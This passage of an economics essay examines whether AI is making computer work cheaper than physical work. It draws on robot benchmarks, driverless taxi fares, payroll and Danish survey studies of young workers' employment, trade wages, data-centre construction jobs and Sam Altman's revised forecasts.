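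General-purpose language models show an even wider spread. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated humanoid. Each model practiced every task five times, then attempted it ten times in new rooms with different lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But the models did badly at loading washing machines and dishwashers, which people still do by hand although the machines have been cheap for decades. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack.

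### From a demonstration to paid work

A robot demonstration usually leaves out several costs that an employer would have to pay, starting with the cost of teaching the robot. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* is an interview with the designer of a set of household challenges, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. Robots mastered them within months, and he admitted he had badly underestimated the robots. But a person had first steered the robot through each task hundreds of times. At five minutes each, 300 of these runs would take 25 hours of labor. That cost is small for a company that can spread it over a thousand robots doing the same job, but teaching a robot to fix a single leak would take far longer than having a plumber fix it.

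Supervising a robot also costs money. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions but often misunderstood their surroundings when using the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict what would happen in an ordinary home. But an owner who can't rule out such mistakes has to pay somebody to watch, and a robot that needs one full-time attendant saves no labor unless it works faster than the attendant could.

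Driverless taxis are the clearest case of a robot doing varied physical work for paying customers. I wouldn't count the Mercedes-Benz trial as another until Google or its partners publish figures on how often people had to step in.

All this makes Altman's 2025 timetable, with agents that year and robots perhaps in 2027, look reasonable so far. The part about agents was more a description than a forecast, because he wrote of them as having already arrived. That was fair for programming but early for whole freelance projects, since four months later the best agent succeeded on only 2.5 percent of the Remote Labor Index.

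Robots arguably already do real-world tasks in the Mercedes-Benz trial, but one that could do a household's laundry unsupervised would be a much bigger change. Forecasts of such robots have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recall a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

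Progress has sped up recently, however. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) has tracked five robot tests since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of systems built for robots. So some of the money companies spend on making computer work cheaper is now improving robots as well.

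Playground, which offers to evaluate robot models for their developers, projects that within a year the best system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. The projection assumes that progress continues for another twelve months at the pace of three exceptional ones. Even then, a person who earned $20 an hour and needed five minutes for the same task would do it for $1.67.

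## What buyers pay and workers earn

Service prices are hard to track because nobody publishes a price list for legal advice or bookkeeping the way AI companies do for tokens. The closest thing in the United States is the consumer price index, for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices for legal work, tax preparation, car repairs, haircuts and many other things. The bureau tries to price the same service each time, so that the index doesn't rise just because customers have switched to something better.

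This method misses some of the ways AI could make computer work cheaper. If someone writes a simple will with a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, they spend almost nothing, but the index doesn't change because the lawyer's fee hasn't changed. An index based on hourly rates also misses the saving when a lawyer charges the same rate but finishes faster. Savings are also missed when people use a chatbot to do physical jobs themselves, such as replacing a tap washer, but this effect is probably smaller.

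Inflation can also hide a fall in real prices. Consumer prices rose by almost 19 percent between June 2021 and June 2025, so a bookkeeper who charged the same monthly fee throughout became about 16 percent cheaper in real terms.

Freelance platforms give a more direct view, because the jobs are small and the platform records what clients pay. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) compared Upwork freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected strongly, such as writing, with freelancers in less affected ones. In the months after ChatGPT came out, freelancers in the strongly affected occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs per month and earned about 5 percent less per month, relative to the others. That suggests they earned roughly 3 percent less per job, though clients may also have been buying smaller jobs. These changes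 are modest, and they date from a time when no model could finish a whole freelance project.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis allow a similar comparison for physical work, because customers can buy nearly the same ride with or without a human driver. In spring 2025, Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected San Francisco fares from Uber, Lyft and Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent. An average ride cost $20.43 with Waymo, $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. Even with a 15 percent tip for the driver, the Uber ride would have cost about $2.50 less than the Waymo ride.

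The fare doesn't show what the ride cost Waymo. Waymo has few cars and plenty of customers who like riding without a driver, so it has no reason to charge less than they will pay. Fares could fall quickly once it has more cars or more driverless competitors. But in 2025 passengers were paying more for a Waymo than for a ride with a human driver, even though Waymo had no driver's wage to cover.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

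Wages and employment are much better documented. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any one time. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Occupations near the top of this ranking are called exposed. Most of them involve a lot of computer work, while construction, for example, ranks low.

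Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations ended up with 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 they started with). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

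Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Firms were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but the rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs wasn't rising.

The type of AI use also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic on whether people ask its Claude models to do a task outright or to help them with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand over the task, and held up or grew where they mostly get help. High interest rates and remote work seem unlikely to explain that pattern.

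There is still good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. Young workers' employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed. The difference halved when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

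Exposed occupations had also boomed in 2020. They have since lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed ones, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the paper, that they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

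Atkinson and Yamco (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found a similar age pattern in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. Employment fell more in exposed occupations only among younger workers, which they say suggests only a slight effect on total unemployment. A Brookings review of the research calls even claims of harm to particular groups premature.

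### The Danish study

Most studies of exposure have to guess which employers use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records of each person's pay and hours, and compared how adopters and similar non-adopters had fared before and after chatbots arrived.

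Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect of chatbots on workers' earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved a lot of time, earned no more or less. Most users (85 percent) said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment fell in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, but it fell just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbot use as at those that did. If AI had let employers manage with fewer juniors, one would expect a larger decline among employers that had adopted it.

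The difference in dates may explain part of the disagreement with the American study. The Danish records end in December 2024, a year and a half before the ADP data do, and agents improved a great deal in between.

The Danish study compares employers that use AI with those that don't, while the American study compares occupations by their exposure to AI. If a restaurant chain starts writing its own advertisements with a chatbot, advertising agencies lose work whether or not they use AI, so comparing agencies wouldn't reveal the loss. Nor would comparing employers reveal a drop in hiring if they all held off on hiring juniors because they expected AI to improve. The American study would pick up both effects, but also anything else that happened to exposed occupations after 2022. The Danish result makes it less likely that firms simply buy AI and stop hiring, but it can't rule out these indirect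 effects.

### Why hiring can fall before pay

Both studies found little change in pay. In the ADP data, base pay and young workers' starting pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations. The data leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of some programmers' earnings, so total pay may have changed more than the records show.

Cutting the pay of existing staff causes resentment and tends to drive away the best people, so employers usually avoid it. Hiring fewer people is much easier. If a company has 100 junior analysts and 20 leave each year, it can hire 10 replacements instead of 20 and have 90 analysts a year later, without dismissing anyone or cutting anyone's salary. Unemployed graduates might accept less, which could eventually pull down starting salaries.

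Pay may also rise for the people who remain. Average weekly pay grew by 7.5 percent nationwide after fall 2022, by 8.5 percent in the industries most exposed to AI and by 16.7 percent in computer systems design, according to Dallas Fed figures reported by Dallas Express. J. Scott Davis, who wrote the analysis, argued that wages and employment would both be falling if AI were simply automating jobs, Fortune reports. He thinks AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and makes knowledge gained through experience more valuable. The Dallas Fed found that wage growth was 0.2 percentage points higher with greater AI exposure in occupations where experience raises pay the most, but slower with greater exposure where experience adds little to pay.

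This is a plausible explanation, but average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm has four senior programmers earning $150,000 each and four juniors earning $80,000 each. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average pay rises by about 10 percent. Some of the 16.7 percent increase in computer systems design could come from this kind of change in staffing.

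### Pay in the trades and data center construction

Pay in the skilled trades didn't pull ahead of pay in software development in the first three years after Altman's prediction, as one would expect it to if the prediction applied to wages. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median electrician earned $60,040 in May 2021 and $62,350 in May 2024, an increase of about 4 percent. The median plumber's pay rose by 5 percent, to $62,970, and the median software developer's by 10 percent, to $133,080. Consumer prices rose by about 17 percent over the same period, so all three occupations lost purchasing power, and the two trades lost a larger share of it.

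These figures end before AI agents became good at programming, and they pool several years of surveys, so recent changes show up late. Since then, demand for some trades has grown quickly because AI companies need buildings. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. The estimate was 212,000 in June 2026. The work goes to electrical contractors, heating and cooling specialists, and builders of utilities and commercial buildings.

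An electrician who is wiring a data center can't rewire a house that week, so the data center boom could make household repairs more expensive near big sites. AI would then widen the price gap between computer work and physical work by making physical work more expensive. Altman's post would look more accurate, although the wider gap would have little to do with how poorly robots do physical work.

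Most of this demand probably won't last. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group cited by Fortune, estimates that the boom will create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent jobs running the data centers.

Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This number and the previous one measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The layoff count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised, and the ADP data suggest that most of the change is happening there. It may also include layoffs that had other causes. In March 2026, Altman complained that almost every company doing layoffs was blaming AI, whether or not AI was the reason, as Lichtenberg reports in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*.

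The monthly figures are also erratic. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October. AI's usefulness can't have changed that much in five months, so the count may reflect how companies explain their layoffs more than what AI can do.

### What happens to the savings

When a service gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it. Take the translation agency that charged $900 for a contract needing twelve hours of a translator's time, and suppose that AI cuts the work to two hours and competition cuts the price to $400. If customers used to order 100 contracts a year and now order 300, this is what happens:

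| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per contract | $900 | $400 |
| Contracts per year | 100 | 300 |
| Total spending | $90,000 | $120,000 |
| Translator hours | 1,200 | 600 |

Customers spend a third more in total because demand has grown more than enough to offset the price cut, but translators still lose half their hours. Customers would have to order 600 contracts to keep all the translators as busy as before. Growing demand can therefore maintain an industry's revenue even while its workers lose work.

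Some professions do seem to have had enough extra demand. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, points out that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that AI would soon make them unnecessary. Employment of human translators has stayed roughly stable, though machine translation came close to human quality years ago. AI has also made lawsuits easier to file, which creates more work for lawyers. But stable employment doesn't mean stable prices, because the same number of translators could be checking far more text at a much lower price per page.

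Price cuts are also small because AI often speeds up only part of a service. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging was originally only about a third of the work. If AI made it free and nothing else changed, a $90,000 project would still cost about $60,000. Narayanan thinks the other two parts may be growing, because more code means more to plan, check and maintain.

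This explains a lot about 2026, but it is less useful for predicting the future. Agents can already help with planning and testing, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't take over more of that work. Liability may be a more lasting obstacle to lower prices, because a firm that accepts the risk will charge for it no matter how little the drafting costs.

Many businesses also haven't changed much yet. In the Census Bureau survey that Goldman uses, 25 percent of American workplaces reported using AI by late 2026. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms did, but most other businesses didn't, so their customers may have seen little benefit so far. Businesses that do use AI may not have reorganized their work around it. Narayanan compares AI to electricity in factories. Owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors and gained little. It took them about 40 years to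 realize they could rearrange the whole building around the assembly line.

Altman now accepts part of this argument. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra released on August 23, 2026, he said he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, with the software business "up for grabs right away" (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*). He said he had been wrong about the speed because the economy has so much inertia and people keep buying from the same companies.

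According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, Altman thought slow adoption would make the transition smoother, but said "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He didn't say which of his forecasts he meant. His June 2021 post gave no date, so slow adoption doesn't contradict it.

Altman mostly blamed the products, which he said hadn't yet changed how people use technology the way the iPhone did. He also gave himself as an example, saying he still catches himself scrolling through his inbox for the least painful message to open, even though he has OpenAI's Codex agent to do his computer work.
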